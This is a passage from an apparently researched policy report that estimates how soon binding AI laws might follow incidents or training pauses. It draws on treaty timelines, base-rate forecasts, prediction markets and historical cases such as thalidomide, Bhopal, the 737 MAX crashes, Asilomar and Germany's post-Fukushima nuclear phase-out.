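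A second list, *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* by KEI, an organization that works on intellectual property, gives shorter times, with a median of 3.6 years for 29 intellectual property agreements and 1.9 years for 21 others. The list contains errors, including a date of 2009 instead of 1999 for the entry into force of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Correcting that date lowers the second group's average from 3.4 years to about 2.9 but barely changes its median.

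The two lists probably differ because KEI's second group consists largely of prominent treaties, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which took nine months, while Mazzega also included regional agreements. The number of ratifications required explains less than one might expect. The UN climate convention needed 50 and took under two years, whereas the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 and took almost eleven.

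A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a new treaty will enter into force two to four and a half years after governments adopt the text. This doesn't include the negotiations or the time between the event and the first meeting. The estimate is also somewhat optimistic because it leaves out treaties that have not yet entered into force. For example, KEI's median excludes a 2005 convention on choice of court agreements, which KEI lists as not in force. That convention took effect in October 2015, more than ten years after it was adopted.

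### Turning a count into a probability

A forecaster with little else to go on can start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past. Take an invented example in which a legislature enacted two AI laws in 60 months. The monthly rate is 2/60, or 1/30. If that rate never changes and each month is independent of the others, the chance of no law in any one month is 29/30. The chance of at least one law within 12 months is then

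1 − (29/30)^12 = 0.33,

or about 33%. Within 24 months it is about 56%.

An estimate based on only two laws is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate gives a 12-month chance of between about 5% and 76%.

There is even less real data for the US Congress. A tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted federal AI law as of May 4, 2026. This was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The tracker listed no enacted federal laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers. One law in the 41 months after ChatGPT's release implies about a 26% chance of at least one such law passing in a 12-month period, with an interval from roughly 1% to 80%. Counting from 2015 instead would give a much lower rate.

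The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is wrong if policy windows open and close. Suppose that in the invented example two incidents had each opened a six-month window, and that each law passed inside one of them. The rate was then two laws in 12 months of open windows, or 1/6 a month, and zero in the other 48 months. On the day a new window opens, the chance of a law within 12 months is about 67%, all of it in the first six months. Once the window has closed, the chance is close to zero until another opens. The constant-rate estimate of 33% is therefore too low when a window opens and too high after it closes. It also stays at 33% as months pass without a law, although each of those months should lower the forecast.

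Real windows close more gradually. Kahn counted *New York Times* articles about four of the disasters and found that coverage had fallen to zero after three years. Congressional hearings mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in the Congress of 1979 to 1980 and three times in that of 1987 to 1988. Yet the House passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in December 1980, 28 months after New York declared an emergency at Love Canal. A rate that declines over two or three years is probably more accurate than one that drops to zero after six months.

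### Counting the events that led to nothing

Starting from a list of laws and looking back for the event behind each one overestimates the chance that an event leads to a law, because it leaves out events that no law followed. In an invented example, 20 serious incidents occur and a law follows four of them within a year, after 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. Those four alone give an average delay of seven months and a monthly rate of 1/7, which implies an 84% chance of a law within a year of the next incident. The other 16 incidents each add 12 months in which no law passed. Including them gives four laws in 220 months, which lowers the chance to 20%.

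Even 20% may overstate an incident's effect. If the same legislature also passed AI laws in 20% of the years without an incident, the incidents made no difference. Luca and colleagues could check for this because they could compare states that had shootings with states that didn't. Disaster histories generally have no such comparison, and they cover disasters chosen because they are famous. Kahn's five disasters were all national media sensations, and he notes that a 1986 chemical spill in Basel, which killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine, received relatively little coverage.

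Recent cases need similar care, since a law that has not passed yet may still pass. Statisticians call such cases censored. The news analysis described above also measured how long China, the EU, Britain and the United States took to issue binding rules after six AI milestones. By the end of 2025, too few of the British and American cases had led to a rule for a median to be calculated. Leaving out the cases without a rule would have made both countries look fast. China's response time was 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4. Both figures run to the same rules, the Interim Measures of August 2023, and the second is shorter because GPT-4 came out later, so the difference is not evidence that China was speeding up.

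### What forecasters expected

Few forecasts of binding AI law exist. Most concern the US Congress, and none of those below covers how soon a law follows a pause or an incident.

Expert panels have mostly answered related questions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. A government could do that under existing powers, so even a correct forecast would not show when a new law will pass. Brandt and Segal report near-unanimous agreement that governments are failing to keep pace with AI in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Their survey for the Council on Foreign Relations looked ahead to 2035.

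Forecasting platforms have run questions directly about legislation. The two covering 2025 were Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which averages a crowd's predictions. Most of the numbers for 2026 are market prices, which can be read roughly as probabilities. Manifold, where people bet play money, has hosted *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* displays a market from the exchange Kalshi, and Miller's (2026) *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* reports the price on another exchange, Polymarket.

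| Source | What had to happen in the United States | Deadline | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Federal bill on AI regulation passes | End of 2025 | January 2025 | 65% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Statute sets binding, AI-specific requirements | End of 2025 | Close of question | 1% (did not happen) |
| Manifold | Law restricts models above a certain size or amount of compute | January 3, 2027 | October 2025 | 13% |
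| Solflare (Kalshi) | Law restricts products that use large language models | January 1, 2027 | March 2026 | 32% |
| Manifold | Federal law preempts state AI regulation | January 3, 2027 | March 2026 | 24% |
| Manifold | Statute or executive order adds an AI safety requirement | End of 2026 | May 2026 | 26% |
| Miller (Polymarket) | Federal AI safety bill becomes law | Before 2027 | May 30, 2026 | 13% |

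Much of the gap between 65% and 1% for the same year comes from timing. The Metaculus figure, from 25 forecasters, was recorded when nearly all of 2025 remained, while the RAND figure is the last one before its question closed, when hardly any time was left. Definitions also matter, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted only mandatory standards, prohibited uses or enforceable compliance mechanisms aimed specifically at AI. It did not regard the TAKE IT DOWN Act as directly regulating AI systems, but the act might have counted under a looser definition.

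Several of the 2026 questions are also broader than they sound. Under the Kalshi rules, a law that stopped Americans from using foreign chatbots would count, even if it put no duty on American developers. An executive order would satisfy the Manifold question on safety requirements, so those traders gave a statute at most a 26% chance. A separate Manifold market on the same question, with hardly any trading, stood at 37% in January. In the preemption market, a law that displaced only some state rules would count, and such a law could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

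All of the 2026 prices predate that summer's training pauses, so they are useful mainly as a record of what people expected without the pauses. Polymarket's 13% covered about seven months, which at a constant rate is 2% a month, or 21% over a full year. That is close to the 26% from the crude count of federal AI laws, but the count rests on one law about intimate images, so the match doesn't mean much.

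## National laws after disasters in technology

The evidence on how soon laws follow technology disasters comes from individual histories rather than a systematic count. The seven disasters and scandals below involved medicines, chemicals, aircraft, gene editing, social media and self-driving cars. Six led to a national law, after delays of three weeks to a little over two years, and the seventh helped to defeat a bill.

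| Event, and country whose law is counted | Date of event | Draft law at that time | Enactment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch livestream (Australia) | March 15, 2019 | None; bill introduced April 3, 2019 | April 5, 2019 | 21 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide (US) | October 11, 1937 (first reports) | Bill introduced June 12, 1933 | June 25, 1938 | 257 |
| Thalidomide (US) | November 1961 (link to birth defects) | Bill short of support, after hearings that began in 1959 | October 10, 1962 | 314 to 343 |
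| Bhopal gas leak (US) | December 2, 1984 | Demands for disclosure; toxic-waste law due for renewal | October 17, 1986 | 684 |
| Gene-edited babies (China) | November 26, 2018 | None; draft presented June 2020 | December 26, 2020 | 761 |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes (US) | October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019 | None; House bill introduced September 2020 | December 27, 2020 | 790 and 658 |
| Uber test-car death (US) | March 18, 2018 | Bill through the House and a Senate committee | None; sponsor gave up December 19, 2018 | No law |

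*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the idea that new regulatory statutes follow crises or scandals as commonplace among scholars, and gives Bhopal and thalidomide as examples. Hand-picked cases like these can't show how often disasters lead to laws. But seven are enough to test, for example, the claim that a quick law requires a draft that already exists, because one quick law without such a draft would refute it.

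### Two drug laws with bills already in Congress

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company had tested the mixture only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. Doctors in Tulsa first reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11 (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The drug killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

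Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize this one only because its label called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a solution, Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to ensure that the drug was recovered.

A bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906 had been in Congress since 1933. Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first draft, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Drug makers attacked the bill, publishers feared for their advertising income, and apple growers objected to limits on insecticide residues. In June 1936 the Senate approved a compromise, but the House rejected it 190 to 70 because it gave the FDA some control over advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when the deaths began.

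FDA's *Part II*, a page from the agency's official history, credits public outcry over the Elixir with reshaping the bill's drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers's evidence supports the first claim better than the second. He thought the disaster could well have happened even under the earlier drafts, which would only have given the FDA firmer grounds for seizing the drug afterwards. The clause that dealt with this problem came after the deaths, when Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, proposed that no company could ship a new drug between states until the government had found that it was not unsafe. The House committee added a fuller version to the main bill.

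The deaths did not settle the older disputes. Supporters of the Federal Trade Commission won it control over food and drug advertising in March 1938, and members of Congress from apple-growing areas were still protesting on the day of the final vote in June. Cavers describes little public outcry. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, for a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after President Franklin Roosevelt signed it, consumer groups were writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. Cavers admitted he was biased, but he took his dates and votes from the congressional record. He also thought some new law had been likely throughout, so it is unclear how much the disaster sped up the law, which came 257 days later.

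The new-drug clause applied from the day of signature. Most of the act applied a year later.

That clause later helped keep thalidomide off the US market. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had withheld approval in the United States, although about 20,000 American patients received the drug in trials.

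The starting date is debatable here. The biographical article *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* reports that the German geneticist Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the birth defects in November 1961, and that Taussig, an American heart specialist, heard about them from a student only in January 1962. Most Americans learned of the danger later still, after *The Washington Post* reported on Kelsey's role. Realtime 1960s' *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws* records that President John F. Kennedy asked for tougher drug laws on August 1. He signed the amendments 70 days later. Birkland's definition of a focusing event fits the summer of 1962 better than November 1961.

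Senator Estes Kefauver had supplied the bill. His hearings, which began in 1959, were about drug prices and marketing, according to the FDA, and his original proposals had too little support in the Senate. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the shock over thalidomide rather than to his three-year investigation. The investigation deserves some of the credit, since it produced the bill that senators amended after the shock.

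Congress amended the bill heavily, dropping most of the provisions meant to increase price competition and emphasizing safety and effectiveness, as *Orphans in the Market* explains. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*). According to the FDA, the law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it tightened control of clinical trials and manufacturing. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* describes as a very effective sedative. The effectiveness requirement owed more to earlier complaints about misleading drug claims, which broadly fits Kingdon's theory.

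Britain experienced the disaster more directly because thalidomide was on sale there, but Parliament did not pass a comparable law until the Medicines Act of 1968, which took effect only in 1971. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, officials were already quietly debating reform when the tragedy made the debate public. They had no stalled bill to revive, and they had to create a licensing authority, while Congress was strengthening one that had existed for decades. Either difference could explain why Britain took years longer.

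### Three weeks in Australia

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. He killed 50 people by the count at the time. Australia's government introduced a bill on April 3 in the Senate, which passed it that day. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the House of Representatives passed it on April 4. The bill received royal assent on April 5 and took effect on April 6, according to Macpherson Kelley's *Australia introduces criminal sanctions for internet, content and hosting providers* (2019).

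The act made it a crime for internet and hosting companies not to tell the federal police within a reasonable time about footage of extreme violence happening in Australia. Companies also had to remove such material if people in Australia could see it, wherever the violence took place. Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Bill 2019* (2019) adds that the country's online safety regulator could issue a notice telling a company that it was hosting the material.

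Technology companies objected to the bill, and the president of the Law Council, which represents Australian lawyers, called it a "knee-jerk reaction to a tragic event" (Conventus Law, 2019). But the government and the main opposition party both supported it, so its critics could not stop it. In *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019 (Cth)*, barnoldlaw (2019) attributes the parties' haste to an election that the government was about to call, and considers the drafting inept.

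The Australian law was quick to write because it added offenses and a notice power to an existing criminal code, and the police and the online safety regulator already existed. A law that sets up a system for testing and licensing products takes more work. The companies the Australian law affected most were also foreign, so politicians there risked little by ignoring them. A country with no frontier developers of its own might face equally weak resistance to an AI law aimed at American developers, but it would have less power over how they train their models.

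### Two years in Washington and Beijing

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The disaster persuaded many members of Congress to support action on chemical accidents in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Environmental groups also stepped up their demands for data on the chemicals that factories released beyond their grounds, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*.

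According to Westword's *Informed Decisions*, the chemical industry and the Reagan administration lobbied hard against the proposal. A year after the leak, the House voted for a public register of emissions by a one-vote majority, which suggests that its opponents nearly won. President Ronald Reagan signed the measure ten months later as part of a law renewing Superfund, the federal toxic-waste program.

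The resulting law required companies to disclose toxic releases but not to reduce them. Companies also had to report what dangerous chemicals they stored, and states had to set up bodies to plan for emergencies. Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (2012) describes the register of toxic releases, which factories must estimate every year, and notes that citizens can sue a company that fails to comply.

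After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months, the law faced much less opposition but took just as long. Congress had previously encouraged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let manufacturers' employees do more of the work of certifying aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The crashes showed a need for the opposite, so Congress had no draft to revive. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President's Desk* that members had reviewed incident reports, consulted experts and held hearings before they drafted the bill. Authorities had grounded the plane in March 2019, so passengers were not flying on it while Congress investigated.

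The House moved quickly once it had a bill. AIN's *House Clears Aircraft Certification Reform Act* (2020) reports that committee leaders introduced the bill in late September 2020 and that the House passed it by voice vote on November 17. Crowell & Moring's *Omnibus Bill Brings Changes to Aircraft Certification System* (2020) explains that negotiators then put a compromise with the Senate into the year-end spending bill, which Congress passed on December 21. Donald Trump signed it six days later. About 18 of the 22 months between the second crash and the signing had gone by before the House bill was introduced.

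The law tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who certify aircraft and required the agency to approve them directly. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* also lists safety management systems for manufacturers, penalties for interfering with certifiers and an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. Manufacturers also had to disclose safety-critical information, according to Shepardson's *FAA to reform new airplane safety approvals after 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The FAA still had to write rules before some of these changes could become binding.

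China took nearly as long to add a single offense to its criminal law. On November 26, 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that his team had helped a couple have gene-edited babies. China already prohibited this, but the Library of Congress (2018) found that ethics guidelines from 2003 carried no penalties, the rules on assisted reproduction allowed fines of only about $4,300 for medical institutions, and the criminal law contained no specific offense.

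According to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China*, Chinese legislators presented a draft amendment to the criminal law in June 2020 and adopted it that December, and it took effect on March 1, 2021. China Daily reports that the amendment made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos into people or animals.

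Lawyers disagree about how much of this was a response to He. Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* calls the embryo clause an obvious countermeasure to the scandal. China Justice Observer argues that the amendment's provisions on public health and biosecurity were mainly meant to stop epidemics, which had become urgent in 2020. The two accounts are compatible, because He's experiment probably explains why the clause exists, while Covid and the legislature's existing plans to amend the criminal law help to explain its timing.

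A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, the Global Times reported, a year before the legislature adopted the new offense. With He already in prison, the legislature had little reason to hurry. *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, an article on the bioethics news site BioEdge, suggests that the law served to justify his imprisonment after the fact, though prosecutors had not needed it to convict him.

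### A death that helped to stop a bill

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The human driver was not paying attention. The car's software detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a person, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

A federal bill on self-driving cars was well advanced at that point. The House had passed one version in 2017, and a Senate committee had approved another, the AV START Act, by that November. Both were meant largely to help the industry. According to a report in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate*, the House version would have let each carmaker sell up to 100,000 self-driving cars a year, with exemptions from safety standards that assume a human driver. Steptoe's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation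 Committee’s AV START Act Advances* explains that the Senate version would have preempted state rules on the cars' safety, cybersecurity and programming.

Some senators had opposed the bill before the fatal crash. In December 2017, Dianne Feinstein of California, whose state already had rules that the bill would displace, said she was strongly against it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that the crash amplified critics' safety concerns and that Feinstein and a handful of other Democrats kept the bill from reaching the Senate floor. Trial lawyers also campaigned against it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018), supporters hoped to attach a revised version to a spending bill in December 2018 but ran out of time.

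Senator John Thune, the main sponsor of the Senate bill to regulate self-driving cars, conceded defeat on December 19, 276 days after Herzberg's death. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) attributes the defeat to objections over privacy, safety and preemption. The opposition began before Herzberg's death, which probably only strengthened it.

The bill's failure left the states free to make their own rules, and in August 2026 states were writing them for driverless trucks, according to Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). In June 2021 the federal road safety regulator had used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving. But Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) shows that in July 2026, more than eight years after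 the Tempe crash, the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how the cars must behave on the road.

When an AI incident occurs, the federal bill furthest along may be one that reduces developers' duties. The incident can then block the only bill close to passing and leave state law as the main constraint.

### How much a waiting draft explains

In the United States, Congress passed laws faster when it already had a bill under consideration. With a bill pending, it took 257 days after the first reports about Elixir Sulfanilamide and about 11 months after Lenz's discovery about thalidomide. Without one, it took 684 days after Bhopal and 658 days after the 737 MAX crashes, even counting from the second. However, Australia legislated quickly without a draft, and the AV START Act failed even though it was already in Congress.

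The Elixir case also suggests that a draft can be useful without containing the provision a disaster prompts. The new-drug clause came after the event, contrary to Kingdon's prediction, and the old bill helped because Congress could add the clause to it. Lawmakers similarly used a Superfund renewal after Bhopal and a spending bill after the aircraft crashes, and China's legislature put its embryo offense into a general amendment with dozens of other changes. For a short AI measure, such as a duty to report incidents, a large bill that has to pass anyway may be more useful than years of work on a separate one.

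The severity of a disaster explains very little about how quickly a law follows. Bhopal killed thousands and led to a law in 22 months, while Christchurch killed about 50 and led to one in three weeks. China legislated after an experiment that killed no one. Distance does not explain the pattern either, because the Christchurch, Bhopal and 737 MAX deaths all happened outside the country that passed the law. Thalidomide also did most of its damage abroad, so Congress was responding largely to a near miss. These cases suggest that a legislature can act without visible harm at home.

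How quickly a new law follows seems to depend less on how clear the culprit is than on whether existing law can deal with them. He Jiankui was the clearest culprit of all, but his case was among the slowest to produce a law, and a Chinese court imprisoned him without needing a new offense. The FDA, by contrast, had to rely on the word "elixir", which made the gap in the law obvious. If prosecutors or regulators can punish an AI developer under current law after an incident, legislators may feel less pressure to write a new one. In Tempe, blame could fall on the driver, the software or the company, which made it harder to agree on what a law should fix.

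When few parties can block a bill, a legislature can act quickly, but it doesn't always do so. China has no opposition party that can block a bill, yet its law took 761 days. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass what it wants, yet Britain took about seven years to legislate after thalidomide. Australia has two chambers and its government needed votes from other parties, but its law passed in two days because the opposition also wanted it, which fits Tsebelis's theory.

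The legislative calendar fits the American cases at least as well as the presence of a draft bill does. All four US laws passed in the last months in which their Congress sat, and the AV START Act died at the same stage. The Elixir and thalidomide disasters came late in the first year of a two-year Congress, with less than a year left before it adjourned. Bhopal and the first 737 MAX crash came within about two months of the start of a new Congress, and each new Congress took nearly its full two years to pass a law. The two disasters with a bill already waiting were also the two with little time left, so these cases cannot separate the effect of the draft from that of the deadline. If AI follows the same pattern, a federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 may have to wait until the second half of 2028.

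## Laws after earlier pauses in research and industry

The grounding of the 737 MAX gave Congress time to write a careful bill, but it also removed the danger that had made a bill urgent. Other pauses have had the same two effects.

A pause leads to law when it holds an activity still long enough for a willing majority to legislate. It replaces law when the pause itself, or the softer rules that people write during it, satisfies enough critics that demand for a statute fades. Germany passed a national statute within five months of pausing its oldest nuclear reactors. In the United States, pauses in gene splicing, deepwater drilling, virus research and police facial recognition led to guidelines, agency rules or nothing, and Congress passed no broad law on any of the four. (The nuclear powers' test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 raised a different question, since only a treaty could bind them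 afterwards.)

### Gene splicing and the law Congress never passed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared they might create a new disease. In *Science* on July 26, 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

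The conference met at Asilomar, in California, the following February. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how lawyers spent the third evening warning the roughly 150 scientists about negligence suits. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. The scientists left more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day, February 27, 1975, they voted that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over," 216 days after it began.

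The day after the vote, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976, 23 months after the letter in *Science*. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants but could not be fined, and companies without federal money did not have to follow them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies complied anyway.

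Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH in 1975, preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists accepted them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He also wanted to act quickly. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that scientists felt less and less bound by the promises made at Asilomar, and that critics in several towns were threatening to push through local rules or bans unless federal standards arrived soon.

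Demand for a federal law peaked two years after the pause ended. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research. The administration drafted a bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in April 1977 and then rewrote. A Senate committee approved his version in July 1977, and House committees approved a different bill in spring 1978. Neither bill reached the floor before that Congress ended.

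Hardly anyone disputed the safety standards, since the main bills would have enforced the NIH guidelines. The argument was largely over whether cities and states could set stricter ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Kennedy wanted to let them, while the House bill had a strong federal override. A similar dispute over preemption helped stop the AV START Act forty years later. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, and their case was getting stronger. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts reviewed evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By Fredrickson's account, legislators' enthusiasm cooled steadily over those two years.

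In December 1978 the government loosened the guidelines, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had regulators look for ways to extend the guidelines to private laboratories under their existing powers. The National Library of Medicine says that the FDA and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. But Johnson, writing in 1982, still describes industry's compliance as voluntary and records only that the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations. Johnson's chronology is more likely to be right because it dates each step and was written during the period. In 1980 a senator proposed a much weaker bill, which would have required private laboratories only to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that bill either.

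The moratorium itself doesn't seem to have relieved the pressure for a law. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that Asilomar had increased public fear, and Kennedy held a hearing two months after the conference. Voluntary action may alert people to a problem that they then want the government to regulate. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) contrasts this hypothesis with the more familiar idea that voluntary action reassures people. The guidelines took the place of a statute, helped by evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared. If the experiments had revealed new dangers, Congress might not have accepted guidelines alone.

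### A city ordinance in seven months

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed a law after a pause in recombinant DNA research. Harvard was planning a laboratory for this research, and the city council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The universities agreed to stop. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the council later extended the moratorium by three months while a citizens' board studied the question.

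On February 7, 1977, 215 days after voting for the moratorium, the Cambridge City Council passed its rules by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, regardless of who funded them, and banned the most hazardous ones. It also required health monitoring of laboratory workers and set up a committee to inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

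The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had wanted to ban the research and voted for the ordinance only after the council rejected his proposal, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Another councilor, Barbara Ackerman, thought a ban would be useless. If scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont," a neighboring town.

The council could act quickly because NIH had already written most of the technical rules and no second chamber had to agree. The pause gave the citizens' board time to work out additions that all nine councilors could vote for. The ordinance remained law after the alarm that produced it had faded. The version in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires a permit that must be renewed every year, and it keeps the NIH guidelines in force locally even if NIH abolishes them.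 Companies had to obey the guidelines in Cambridge, even if they could treat them as voluntary in much of the country.

### Germany's three months

A 2002 law to phase out nuclear power in Germany allotted each reactor a quantity of electricity to generate, after which it had to close, but set no final date. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Four days later, Merkel's government declared a three-month moratorium. Eight of the country's 17 reactors would stay offline while authorities carried out checks and the government reconsidered its policy, according to World Nuclear News' *RWE appeals against German moratorium*.

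The government decided on May 30 to close the eight reactors for good, and the cabinet approved the necessary bills on June 6, according to the Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the law on June 30 by 513 votes to 79, with 8 abstentions (*Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1*, 2011). The Social Democrats and the Greens voted with the governing parties, and most of the votes against came from the Left party, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, cleared the law on July 8.

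The act is dated July 31, which was 142 days after the disaster and 138 days after the moratorium began. The *Dossier Atomausstieg und Lex Asse* (2013) reprints its text, which ended the operating rights of the eight reactors on August 6. The other nine had to close on fixed dates, the last by the end of 2022.

Germany's 2011 nuclear phase-out law required little new policy. Parliament cancelled the 2010 extension of plant lifetimes and added closing dates to the phase-out it had chosen in 2002. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, wanted to go faster than the government, and their own bill would have closed eight older plants on June 15, according to a Bundestag committee report. Merkel's coalition had been the most reluctant of those with the power to block the law, and once it changed its position, nobody else could stop it. The operators fought the law in court but could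 not block it in parliament, so industry's consent is helpful but not essential.

The moratorium's effect is harder to determine. The law received 513 votes, so it would probably have passed even if the reactors had kept running. But the moratorium gave the government three months to choose a policy, and by the time of the vote the country had managed without the eight reactors for longer than that. This probably made closing them permanently look less risky.

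The pause was also illegal, at least in the state of Hesse. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2011), parliament's research service, noted that the government's statements on March 14 and 15 left unclear whether it was suspending the extra electricity quantities that parliament had granted by statute or ordering temporary closures under its power to supervise reactors. On March 18 Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to shut its two Biblis reactors. RWE complied and sued. The state's administrative court ruled that the ministry had acted illegally, as World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the ruling in December 2013.

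By then the statute had kept the Biblis plants closed for more than two years, so the dispute was only about money. EnBW, another operator, claimed €261 million and got nothing. It had announced in April 2011 that it would not contest the moratorium in court, and according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*, the judge counted this against it. The decision gives companies a reason to sue as soon as a government orders them to stop.

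The statute fared better in court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of it, holding that legislators could use Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out even without new findings about danger. It also found that parliament had failed to provide for investments that operators had made because of the 2010 extension, and for electricity quantities from 2002 that two companies could no longer use. The court told parliament to correct this by June 30, 2018. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that the correction never entered into force. Although the law had passed in less than five months, the government did not settle with the operators until 2021, ten years later, for about €2.4 billion.

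### Drilling rules without a drilling law

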